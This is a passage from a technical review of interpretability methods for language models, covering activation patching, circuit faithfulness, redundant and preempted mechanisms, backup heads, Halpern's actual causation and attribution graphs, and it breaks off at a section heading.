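Neither task's circuit works for the other task, but the mixed circuit scores well on both because it combines the two circuits. Of its connections, 15 percent appeared only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the box circuit and 28 percent in both. As with the mixed sample that Saynova and colleagues tested, you can't tell from the average that it covers different mechanisms.

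The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did. In one Qwen model, the circuit for naming the object in the first box on a list scored 0.93 on questions about that box but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

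Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The prompts fell into two groups by sentence pattern, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. In one case, the researchers tried to encourage plural verbs by patching a circuit found on another prompt, but the model favored singular ones.

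*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit from a single run, without a contrast prompt. The method starts with the parts that directly raise the answer's logit and works backward through the signals that made each attention head attend where it did. On the indirect object task, GPT-2's circuits depended on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's depended on smaller differences in wording. The same head could receive different signals in different groups of prompts, which a list of important heads would not have shown. But the method explains only where heads attend, which is one part of how a model computes an answer.

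#### Different circuits do not always mean different mechanisms

Different circuits can also do the same thing. Makou and colleagues searched for circuits that perform the copying task on rarer and more common words, running three searches for each type of word. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections appeared in all three searches for the same type. Yet the circuits worked equally well on the prompts used to find the others. Connections that seemed specific to one type of word improved copying of the other types 81 to 97 percent as much as they improved copying of their own type, depending on the model. The network had several routes for the same computation, and the search had picked among them somewhat arbitrarily.

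Testing each circuit on the other's prompts therefore gives better evidence than comparing their connections. The pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's prompts are good evidence of different mechanisms. The lack of overlap that Wu and colleagues found is weaker evidence, except in the case where one circuit had the wrong effect on the other's prompts.

Circuits also seem to vary more between prompts when the parts are smaller. Li and Subramani selected the most important tenth of the parts for each prompt, then combined those that recurred in at least half the prompts into a circuit for the task. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, the task circuit typically covered 88.6 percent of a single prompt's circuit. When they were individual neurons, it covered 3.9 percent.

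These circuits weren't specific to their tasks, so the first figure is weak evidence that the model does much the same thing on every prompt. In the EAP-IG results, switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. The same few MLP layers seem to matter for almost every task. Recall and calculation may both use them, so finding that an answer depends on one of these layers does little to show whether the model recalled the answer or calculated it.

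#### Faithfulness on a single prompt

Scoring a circuit on one prompt avoids averaging, but the score can get worse as connections are added. For one prompt in the study by Wu and colleagues, a circuit with 31 connections missed a perfect faithfulness score by 0.27. As they added connections, the gap grew to about 80.

Much of this came from the division in the formula. Suppose the model's preference differs by only 0.05 between the original and the contrast prompt, while the circuit produces a difference of 0.25. Faithfulness is then 0.25 / 0.05 = 5, which looks terrible even though the circuit is off by only 0.20. Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme scores usually came from prompts where the model's preference hardly changed.

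When explaining one answer, it is safer to patch activations on the prompt that produced it than to rely on a circuit from the literature, and to report the raw change in logits. Testing several pairs of contrasting prompts helps show whether a part matters for the question or only for one pair.

### Separating recall from computation

Lasy and colleagues used patching to look for the circuits behind word-for-word recitation in GPT-Neo-125M. They shortened the beginnings of memorized passages until the model was about to diverge from them, and made two kinds of contrast.

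The first kind concerned the start of recitation. After a sentence about a South Korean fencer, the model would have continued with "who", while the memorized text had a period. The contrasting prompt was a similar sentence about a sprinter. The model had not memorized this sentence but did continue it with a period. The second kind concerned continuing to recite the memorized text. The model continued one prompt, ending in "a Pakistani field", with "hockey", and the other, ending in "a Pakistani politician", with "who".

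Lasy and colleagues found a circuit of 141 connections, 0.43 percent of the total, for starting to recite memorized text, and a circuit of only 14 for continuing. Noising the larger circuit on prompts that test continuing cut the share of memorized next tokens from 97 to about 13 percent. The smaller circuit worked much less well on prompts that test starting. The researchers conclude that starting to recite involves mechanisms that continuing does not.

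The contrasts don't rule out simpler explanations. "Hockey" often follows "field" in ordinary English, so the 14 connections may just carry the last word to the output. The larger circuit may help choose between "who" and a period in any short biography. Lasy and colleagues were skeptical of the 14-connection circuit. They also found that their circuits did poorly when they replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from the contrast prompts.

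Makou and colleagues had a clearer case, because they trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms. One cue required the model to copy a token from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and recall an answer from pairs learned in training. In six of the models, switching off groups of parts confirmed that copying and recall relied on different groups. The circuit search then found different connections for each, and the two circuits also did different things. Patching can therefore separate recall from copying, at least when they rely on different parts of the model.

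The networks in *Reason to Rote* had no such separation. The overlap between their circuits is weak evidence that memory relied on the general method, because Li and Subramani found a lot of overlap even between unrelated tasks. The researchers also damaged memorized answers by removing an intermediate step, which is stronger evidence.

Yan and colleagues' neuron experiments on leaked mathematics problems measured effects over whole tests, so they don't show how the model solved any one problem. A more specific test is possible when the intermediate steps are known. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by computing 21 and then 42. A researcher with access to the activations could run the model on (4 + 21) × 2 + 9, where the second step gives 50 and the answer is 59. They could then save the activation that seems to carry the 50 and, in the original problem, replace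 the activation for 42 with it.

If the model adds 7 to whatever that activation represents, it should now answer 57. Neither problem has that answer, so the patch can't simply have carried over a finished answer. An answer of 57 would also mean that any stored 49 was too weak to keep the answer at 49. If the answer stays at 49, the model may have recalled it, or it may keep a copy of the 42 elsewhere.

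### When a patch activates a dormant path

An activation carries many kinds of information, so researchers often patch only one direction in it, such as one that seems to separate Texas from California. If $h$ is the original activation, $h'$ the one from the contrast prompt and $v$ a direction of length 1, the new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \big[(h'-h)\cdot v\big]\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the answer through a path the model wasn't using. Suppose an activation has two directions at right angles. The value along the first differs between the Texas and California prompts, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the value along the second, and −1 there makes the model answer "Sacramento". That value is 0 for both prompts. Now let $v$ lie halfway between the two directions.

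| Activation | First direction (not read) | Second direction (read) |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Oakland prompt | −1 | 0 |
| Dallas prompt after patching along $v$ | 0 | −1 |

The patch has turned a difference in the first direction into a change in the second, and the answer becomes "Sacramento". Replacing the whole activation would set the first direction to −1 and leave the second at 0, so the answer would stay "Austin". The patch can therefore wrongly suggest that the researcher has found where the model stores the state.

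Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in experiments on indirect objects and on factual recall. To detect them, one can remove the component of $v$ that later layers don't read and patch along what remains. In the example, this leaves only the second direction, along which the two prompts have the same value, so the patch has no effect.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion, so the check may reject good explanations. They also argued that the examples in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

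The definition may be too broad for judging explanations in general, but to explain why the model answered "Austin", we need to know what happened in the original run. If the activation has the same value on both prompts in every direction that later layers read, it can't have given those layers the information that the state was Texas and not California, even if patching it changes the answer.

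## When two mechanisms would each have given the answer

Activation patching resembles the but-for test that courts use, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test fails when something else would have produced the same result. A model that has stored an answer and can also compute it may still give that answer when researchers remove either mechanism, so removing one at a time can suggest that neither mattered.

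Mueller illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have shattered the bottle, so by the but-for test neither throw broke it. This is overdetermination, in which two causes are active and each would have been enough for the effect. In a second version, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and another would have produced it if the first had been absent. By the but-for test, neither throw broke the bottle in this version either, although Suzy's clearly did and Billy's did not.

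Redundant causes are rare in daily life, but Mueller expects them to be common in neural networks because researchers can often delete much of a network with little loss of performance. For example, two neurons might each be able to push a third close to its maximum activation. Removing either one would barely change the third, so a search that tests one neuron at a time would miss both. Such a search could also consistently miss certain kinds of information, because networks may store some kinds more redundantly than others.

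Contributions inside a network usually add up, so removing one of two mechanisms often causes a measurable drop. Mueller concedes this and notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

### Lookup and computation in numbers

Suppose a model answers a sum correctly, and the highest-scoring wrong answer has a logit of 3. A lookup mechanism adds 4 to the logit of the right answer, and a computing mechanism adds 5, for a total of 9. The right answer still wins if we remove either mechanism, with a logit of 5 without lookup or 4 without computation, and loses only if we remove both.

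Removing either mechanism alone leaves the answer correct but lowers its logit by 4 or 5, so an experimenter can detect both mechanisms by measuring the logit instead of correctness.

Logits are less helpful if lookup suppresses computation whenever it finds the sum in memory. The right answer then has a logit of 4, all from lookup. Removing lookup ends the suppression, and computation produces a logit of 5. The measured effect of lookup is 4 − 5 = −1, so lookup appears to lower the right answer's logit even though it produced the answer.

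| Intervention | Logit if both mechanisms are active | Logit if lookup suppresses computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 |
| Remove lookup | 5 | 5 |
| Remove computation | 4 | 4 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove lookup and hold computation at its actual value | 5 | 0 |

In the last row, computation keeps its value from the original run. If lookup had suppressed computation, that value is 0, so removing lookup now lowers the logit from 4 to 0, which restores lookup's measured effect of 4. If both mechanisms were active, computation keeps its value of 5 and the answer stays correct.

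The first four rows have the same pattern of right and wrong answers in both columns, so an experimenter who only removes mechanisms and only records whether the answer is right cannot tell overdetermination from preemption.

### Dividing the answer into shares

One response to overdetermination is to divide the answer between the mechanisms. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, imagines the participants joining one at a time and averages what each adds over all possible orders. Let $v$ be 1 if the model answers correctly with a given set of mechanisms and 0 otherwise. With lookup $L$ and computation $C$ both active, lookup's share is

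$$\phi_L = \tfrac12\big[v(L)-v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(L,C)-v(C)\big] = \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12$$

Adding lookup first changes the answer from wrong to right, but adding it after computation changes nothing because the answer is already right. The same holds for computation, so averaging over the two orders gives each mechanism half the credit.

The experiment shows that either mechanism is enough and that the model needs at least one. Each mechanism gets a share of one half because the method requires the shares to add up to the whole and interchangeable mechanisms to get equal shares. The shares would be the same if computation added 50 to the logit instead of 5. They would also be the same if the model needed both mechanisms, since each would then contribute nothing when added first and everything when added second. A share of one half therefore doesn't show whether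 the model needed that particular mechanism.

Equal shares are most misleading under preemption. When lookup suppresses computation, the model still answers correctly with the same sets of mechanisms as before, so each mechanism again gets one half, even though computation contributed nothing. Switching to logits makes this worse, because lookup then gets 1.5 of the 4 points and computation 2.5.

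Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe the same mistake outside neural networks. A bank checks credit scores only for male applicants and rejects everyone else. It rejects Alice, who also has bad credit. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, tends to divide responsibility about evenly between Alice's gender and her credit score, even though the bank never checked her score.

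Another measure, which Urbaniak and colleagues attribute to Chockler and Halpern, gives a cause a responsibility of $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other variables one must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on that cause. If lookup and computation are both active and either would give the answer alone, the answer depends on each only after the other is removed, so each has a responsibility of one half. If the model needs both, each has a responsibility of 1, and the total is 2 because the measure does not divide responsibility between causes. If lookup suppresses computation, lookup has a responsibility of 1, because the answer depends on it when computation is held at its actual, suppressed value, so $k = 0$.

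"Half the answer came from computation" is a convention for reporting the result. It can be useful for comparing many parts of a network, but the list of removals and their outcomes contains more information.

### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, studies actual causes, meaning the causes of a particular event rather than general rules such as "smoking causes cancer". With Judea Pearl, Halpern proposed a definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version. It describes a situation by variables and by equations that determine their values. Setting $X = x$ is then an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

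1. $X$ had the value $x$, and the outcome happened.
2. There is a set of variables $W$, possibly empty, such that holding them at their actual values $w$ and changing $X$ to some other value $x'$ prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of $X$ satisfies the first two conditions. This matters when $X$ combines several variables.

When $W$ is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. Holding other variables fixed lets the definition handle preemption. In Hall's example, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw.

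The earlier versions also allow variables in $W$ to take values they did not actually have, as long as the proposed cause would still have been enough for the outcome under certain further changes. Halpern's example of overdetermination is a forest fire where lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough. Under the earlier versions, we can suppose there was no match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause by itself. The 2015 version does not allow this, so only the lightning and the match together count as a cause, and each is part of it.

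| Test | Both mechanisms active | Lookup suppresses computation |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test on correctness | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Each is a cause | Only lookup is a cause |
| Halpern, 2015 | Together they are a cause, and each is part of it | Only lookup is a cause |

All three versions require variables that record what actually happened. If a description of Hall's example mentions only the throws and the broken bottle, it has the same structure as the forest fire, and Suzy's and Billy's throws have equal status. For a language model, one therefore has to know how active the lookup and computing mechanisms each were on the prompt, not just that the model has both.

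The choice of variables can also change what counts as a cause. Halpern adds a variable for "a match without lightning" to the forest fire model, and lets the fire depend on that variable and on the lightning. Lightning is then the only cause, and the match is not even part of a cause, although the fire itself hasn't changed. Halpern considers this an advantage, since the variables we include reflect what we want to know.

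That freedom is less helpful when we want to know what a network did. The new variable gives the forest fire the same equations as a model in which lookup suppresses computation, but in a network we can check whether this suppression happens by measuring the computation mechanism's activity with and without lookup. Researchers should include such a variable only if it corresponds to something they can measure and change.

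Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, raises a different objection. Jane gives Bob half of a deadly dose of poison, and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, the 2015 definition does not count Jane as even part of the cause, because changing Julie's dose alone would have saved Bob. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane becomes part of the cause. It seems odd that Jane's role should depend on what else Julie could have done.

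The choice of replacement for an activation can also change which mechanisms count as the cause. Suppose lookup adds 2 to the right answer's score, computation adds 5, and the rival answer scores 3. Zero ablation of computation lowers the right answer's score to 2, so the rival wins and computation alone counts as the cause. Mean ablation instead replaces computation's activation with an average. If that average still contributes 1.5, the right answer scores 3.5 and wins. Researchers must then remove lookup as well to make the answer wrong, so lookup counts as part of the cause.

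Dyrkolbotn proposes treating a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that something blocked it. This rule is sensible for networks too. A mechanism that was active and pushed toward the right answer should count as contributing unless measurements show that something blocked its signal.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers first encountered this problem in a language model while studying the indirect object task with Mary and John. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small does the task and found 26 attention heads that account for most of its performance. Three of them, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences about three unrelated people, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to copy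 the name.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model given factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer directly contributed to the logit of the model's top answer, and how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because later layers also lose the original output, but in most layers it was smaller.

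To find out why, they replaced one attention layer and measured the contributions of all the later layers. In the examples they show, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late MLP layers that had been lowering the top answer's logit lowered it less. The researchers named this self-repair after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads. On average, the repair was only partial. The self-repair was surprising because the developers had not used dropout, which might have led the network to develop backup components.

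#### Taking over or letting go

In the Chinchilla model, an attention layer that contributes more may be able to produce the answer itself, but an MLP layer that stops opposing the answer may not. Suppose a head adds 6 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron subtracts a third of whatever the head adds, so the logit is 4. Removing the head removes both the 6 and the −2, so the logit falls by 4 instead of 6. The smaller drop looks like repair, but the neuron could never have produced the answer.

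Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like this. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect. They then changed the signal from these neurons in steps. At $\lambda = 1$ it had its normal value, at 0 it favored neither answer, and at −1 it had the value from the opposite statement. The contribution of a later part $r$ approximately followed a straight line:

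$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If a part switched on only when the main signal was missing, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. Of 81 directions and neurons that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had negative slopes, so they supported the answer more, or opposed it less, as the main signal weakened. The fitted lines also predicted the contributions at half steps, which the researchers had not used for fitting, with a typical error of 9 percent of each part's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test on the indirect object task followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

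This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these tasks, but it leaves open whether the parts could have produced the answer. That depends on $\text{own}_r$, a part's contribution when the main signal is neutral. If $\text{own}_r$ is clearly positive, the part can help produce the answer without the main signal, even if its response is gradual. If it is zero or negative, the part has only stopped opposing the answer.

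#### Interactions on the same task

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare noising and denoising to measure how much a part's effect depends on the rest of the network. The interaction is the difference:

$$\text{interaction}(M) = \text{noising}(M) - \text{denoising}(M)$$

In the example where lookup suppresses computation, noising lookup gives −1. If neither mechanism favors the right answer on the contrast prompt, denoising lookup gives 4, so the interaction is −5. If both mechanisms are active and neither suppresses the other, noising and denoising lookup both give 4, so the interaction is 0.

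GPT-2's strongest name mover head had an average effect of 2.575 when denoised but only 0.294 when noised, which ranked it twelfth instead of first. Simple removal therefore nearly missed even the main head, though Mueller expected it to find the component that produced the answer and miss only its backup.

A negative interaction does not prove preemption, because it also arises when two active parts push a third toward its maximum. Researchers cannot avoid the problem by relying on denoising, which nearly missed nine heads that help detect the repeated name because those heads matter only when other heads are present to use their signal.

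The backup heads are also a mixed group. Four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, but for three of these four, the effect of removing the head hardly changed once the name movers were gone. For another backup head, the effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. For yet another, it went from −0.36 to 0.24, so that head opposed the right answer in the intact model and supported it after the name movers were removed.

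### Removing the main parts first

If a backup is silent in the intact model, one way to find it is to remove the main parts and look again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a systematic search. The researcher supplies a set $S$ of parts already known to matter. For every other part $u$, the method measures the effect of removing $u$ with $S$ present and with $S$ removed, and ranks the parts by how much the effect grows:

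$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

The effect $E$ is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts and positions. Researchers can compute it without knowing the right answer. A head that is equally important in both conditions scores zero.

Gong and colleagues prove that a comparison of this kind is necessary. A perfectly silent backup can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact model as a part that does nothing, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish them. Removing all of $S$ at once also reveals combinations that tests of pairs would miss, such as a backup that becomes active only when all three name movers are gone.

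In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers reduced the lead of the right name over the wrong one from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then tested whether the method could pick out these eight from the 141 remaining heads. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for the best method that examines only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was about 40 percent, so the method was not just finding heads that respond to any disturbance.

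A head can rank highly without repairing anything, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again and froze the method's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model so that they could not respond. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were frozen, although the result for random heads varied widely. This is direct evidence that the response of the chosen heads had been supporting the correct answer.

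The evidence from other tasks is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with more growth tended to account for more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

The method is designed for preemption, where one mechanism suppresses another, and can miss overdetermination, where both are active and either would be enough. If lookup suppresses computation, removing computation changes the logit by 0 while lookup is intact and by 5 once lookup is removed, and the method detects computation from that increase. If both are active and their contributions add up, removing computation changes the logit by 5 in either case, so there is no increase to detect. To find that kind of redundancy, researchers have to remove combinations of mechanisms and check when the answer itself changes.

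### Holding later parts at their actual values

Conditional co-ablation finds the backup, but it does not correct the score of the part that did the work. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues do this by applying Halpern's idea to activation patching. They patch a set of parts $M$ and hold some later parts $W$, which they call witnesses, at the values they had on the original prompt:

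$$\text{effect}(M; W) = Y(x) - Y\big(x;\, M \leftarrow M(x'),\, W \leftarrow W(x)\big)$$

As before, $Y$ is the logit difference, $x$ the original prompt and $x'$ the contrast prompt. The witnesses cannot compensate for the patch because they do not respond to it. The last row of the table of interventions shows this case with lookup as $M$ and the suppressed computation as $W$, and lookup again has an effect of 4.

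The method reversed the ranking on the indirect object task.

| Group of heads in GPT-2 small | Ordinary patching | With witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Ordinary patching made the backups look about five times as important as the name movers, the heads they back up. With witnesses, the name movers had almost twice the effect of the backups. The backups still had a substantial effect, so they were also contributing to the answer. All four effects are averages over pairs of prompts, so they do not establish which heads produced "Mary" in any one sentence.

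The result also depends on which components we hold fixed as witnesses. Some heads in GPT-2 affect the answer by changing where the name mover heads attend. If we hold the name movers fixed, patching these earlier heads can no longer change the answer by that route, so they will seem unimportant even though they helped produce it. If we hold everything downstream of a component fixed, we measure only its direct contribution to the output.

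Halpern's definition requires that a suitable set of witnesses exist, but a network has far too many sets to try them all. Urbaniak and colleagues instead sample sets at random and average the results, and *Slaying the Hydra* does the same. This makes the calculation feasible, but if only a few sets reveal a dependence, the sample can miss them, or the other sets can outweigh them in the average.

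Vaidyanathan and colleagues also built witnesses into an automatic search for circuits. Holding all eligible later heads fixed made the circuits worse on all three of their measures in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In a Qwen3 model, it made the circuits more specific to their task, but they reproduced the model's behavior less well, and removing them did less damage. So although using witnesses works well in the textbook case, holding as much as possible fixed is not a good general rule.

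### Applying these methods to one prompt

The formula for witnesses already works on a single pair of prompts, and conditional co-ablation would work on a single prompt without the averaging. Average results can't replace these individual tests because they don't hold for every prompt. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, removing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small did less damage on average than removing only the 26 in the published circuit. This was true for 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, so applying the average to any of the other 140 would have led to the wrong conclusion.

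Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and earlier tests have found some parts that identify Texas and others that recall "Austin" directly from the name Dallas. The researcher would need a contrast prompt that changes the output of both mechanisms. They would run the Dallas prompt with the model intact, with each mechanism removed in turn, and with both removed. In each run, they should record the logits of "Austin" and the highest-scoring alternative, and how strongly each mechanism is active.

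If removing direct recall makes the Texas mechanism more active, the researcher should repeat the removal while holding the Texas mechanism at its original value. If "Austin" is then no longer the top answer, the model had relied on recall, and the Texas mechanism was a backup. The answer was overdetermined if both mechanisms were active from the start, neither responds to the other's removal, and "Austin" stops being the top answer only when both are removed. In that case, either mechanism was enough to produce the answer, so neither can be singled out as the one that did.

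Rerunning the same patch on the same prompt would give essentially the same numbers. The uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of contrast. Ahmad and colleagues point out that setting an activation to zero or to an average removes a different amount of the relevant signal on each prompt, and can even reverse it. Using several contrasts and weakening each mechanism in steps is therefore better than relying on one replacement.

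The researcher should also choose the witnesses in advance, for instance by using similar prompts to find the parts that respond when recall is missing. With 100 later heads there are about $10^{30}$ possible sets, and someone who keeps trying new ones may find support for almost any conclusion. Holding parts fixed can also create a combination of activations that the network would never produce by itself, because each witness keeps its value from the original run while the rest of the network no longer matches it.

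The procedure would also need testing on single answers whose source is known. The small transformers that Makou and colleagues trained to copy on one cue and recall on another would be a good start, because researchers could train them on prompts where both mechanisms give the same answer.

All of this assumes that researchers can remove one mechanism without damaging the other. In Du and colleagues' addition network, memory used many of the same parts as the general method. Removing those shared parts would stop both, so the answer would seem to depend on a single mechanism. Researchers would have to find a smaller difference between the two, such as the neurons whose activations changed during memorization, before they could test whether either would have been enough alone.

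## Tracing a single answer through the whole network

Activation patching requires a contrast prompt and some idea of which parts to test. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that starts with one prompt and one answer and maps the steps between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build this map, called an attribution graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, beginning with the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

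### Building the graph

MLP layers are the main obstacle to following a network's steps. A neuron often responds to many unrelated things, and a recognizable concept is usually spread over many neurons. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained a substitute for the MLP layer to get around this. Their transcoder receives the same input as the layer and learns to produce the same output. But it has many more units, called features, and only a few are active at a time.

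Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalizes the difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$. It also penalizes feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate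 it most and the tokens it makes more likely.

Running a model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers works only moderately well, because errors build up from layer to layer. In an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50 percent of the test prompts. The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns, which are the weights that determine how much each position copies from the others.
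2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction plus an error term, the part that the transcoder missed.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the model's rescaling factors at their recorded values.
4. Calculate how much each token, active feature and error term contributes to every later feature and to the answer's logit.
5. Remove the parts that have little influence on the answer.
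6. Group features that have similar roles, and test the groups by changing them in the original model.

The corrected version gives the same output as the original model. However, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this match holds for only one prompt, because the error terms are specific to that prompt.

Fixing the attention patterns in step 3 makes step 4 simple, because the effect of one feature on another is then linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its contribution to feature $t$ is

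$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where the weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the paths from $s$ to $t$ that do not pass through another feature. The contributions to $t$ add up to its input, which JumpReLU then compares with the threshold. With invented numbers, a "say Austin" feature might receive 3 from "Texas" features, 2 from "say a capital" features and 1 from "Dallas" features, for a total input of 6.

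Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the contributions and scale them so that the inputs to each feature add up to 1. If $N$ is the table of scaled contributions, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

In the example, "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies 0.6 of the input to the answer's logit, the influence of "Texas" along this path is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The default setting keeps the features responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the answer, which typically leaves a tenth of the features.

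The grouping in step 6 is manual and partly subjective. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that would reduce this work.

### From Dallas to Austin

For "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contains the two expected steps. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Together, "Texas" and "say a capital" activate "say Austin". The graph also has positive connections from "Dallas" features directly to "Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and also uses a shortcut.

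The researchers tested the two-step route in the original model by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

They also built a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" and identified its "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps with other places also worked, although features for places that were not US states sometimes needed stronger activation. These swaps are much better evidence than finding "Texas" with a probe.

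#### The share of each route

The direct connections were active in the graph, so the shortcut seems to have been more than an inactive backup. Lindsey and colleagues give no figures for how much each route contributed, and figures calculated from the graph would be hard to interpret.

One reason is that features have thresholds. Suppose the "say Austin" feature in the invented example needs an input of at least 4 to be active. Without the 1 from "Dallas", it still receives 5 and stays active. Without the 3 from "Texas", it receives only 3 and switches off. The feature therefore doesn't need the contribution from "Dallas", even though its share is one sixth, but it does need the one from "Texas", whose share is one half. The measure of influence also ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature that makes "Austin" less likely when it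 is about to be the next word, and this feature would count as influential too.

The direct connections may also be partly a product of the transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. With the ordinary transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues also saw "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer transcoder didn't show. A connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" could similarly hide a step through Texas that the original network takes in a later layer. Even a real direct connection might be only a loose association between the two cities, not a stored answer to the whole question.

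The suppression experiments do not measure each route's share either, because the researchers set features to a negative multiple of their original value. Suppose the two-step route adds 5 to the logit of "Austin", the direct route adds 2, and the best rival has a logit of 1. Setting the two-step route to zero leaves "Austin" with 2, so it still wins. Reversing the route's sign gives −5 + 2 = −3, so "Austin" loses. Someone who ran only the reversal might conclude that the answer depended on Texas, although the direct route alone would have been enough.

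Ameisen and colleagues use such strong changes because they suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. Strong changes are reasonable for checking that a group of features has the expected role. But to compare the routes, researchers would need the same gradual removals as in a test for overdetermination.

### Two paths that need each other

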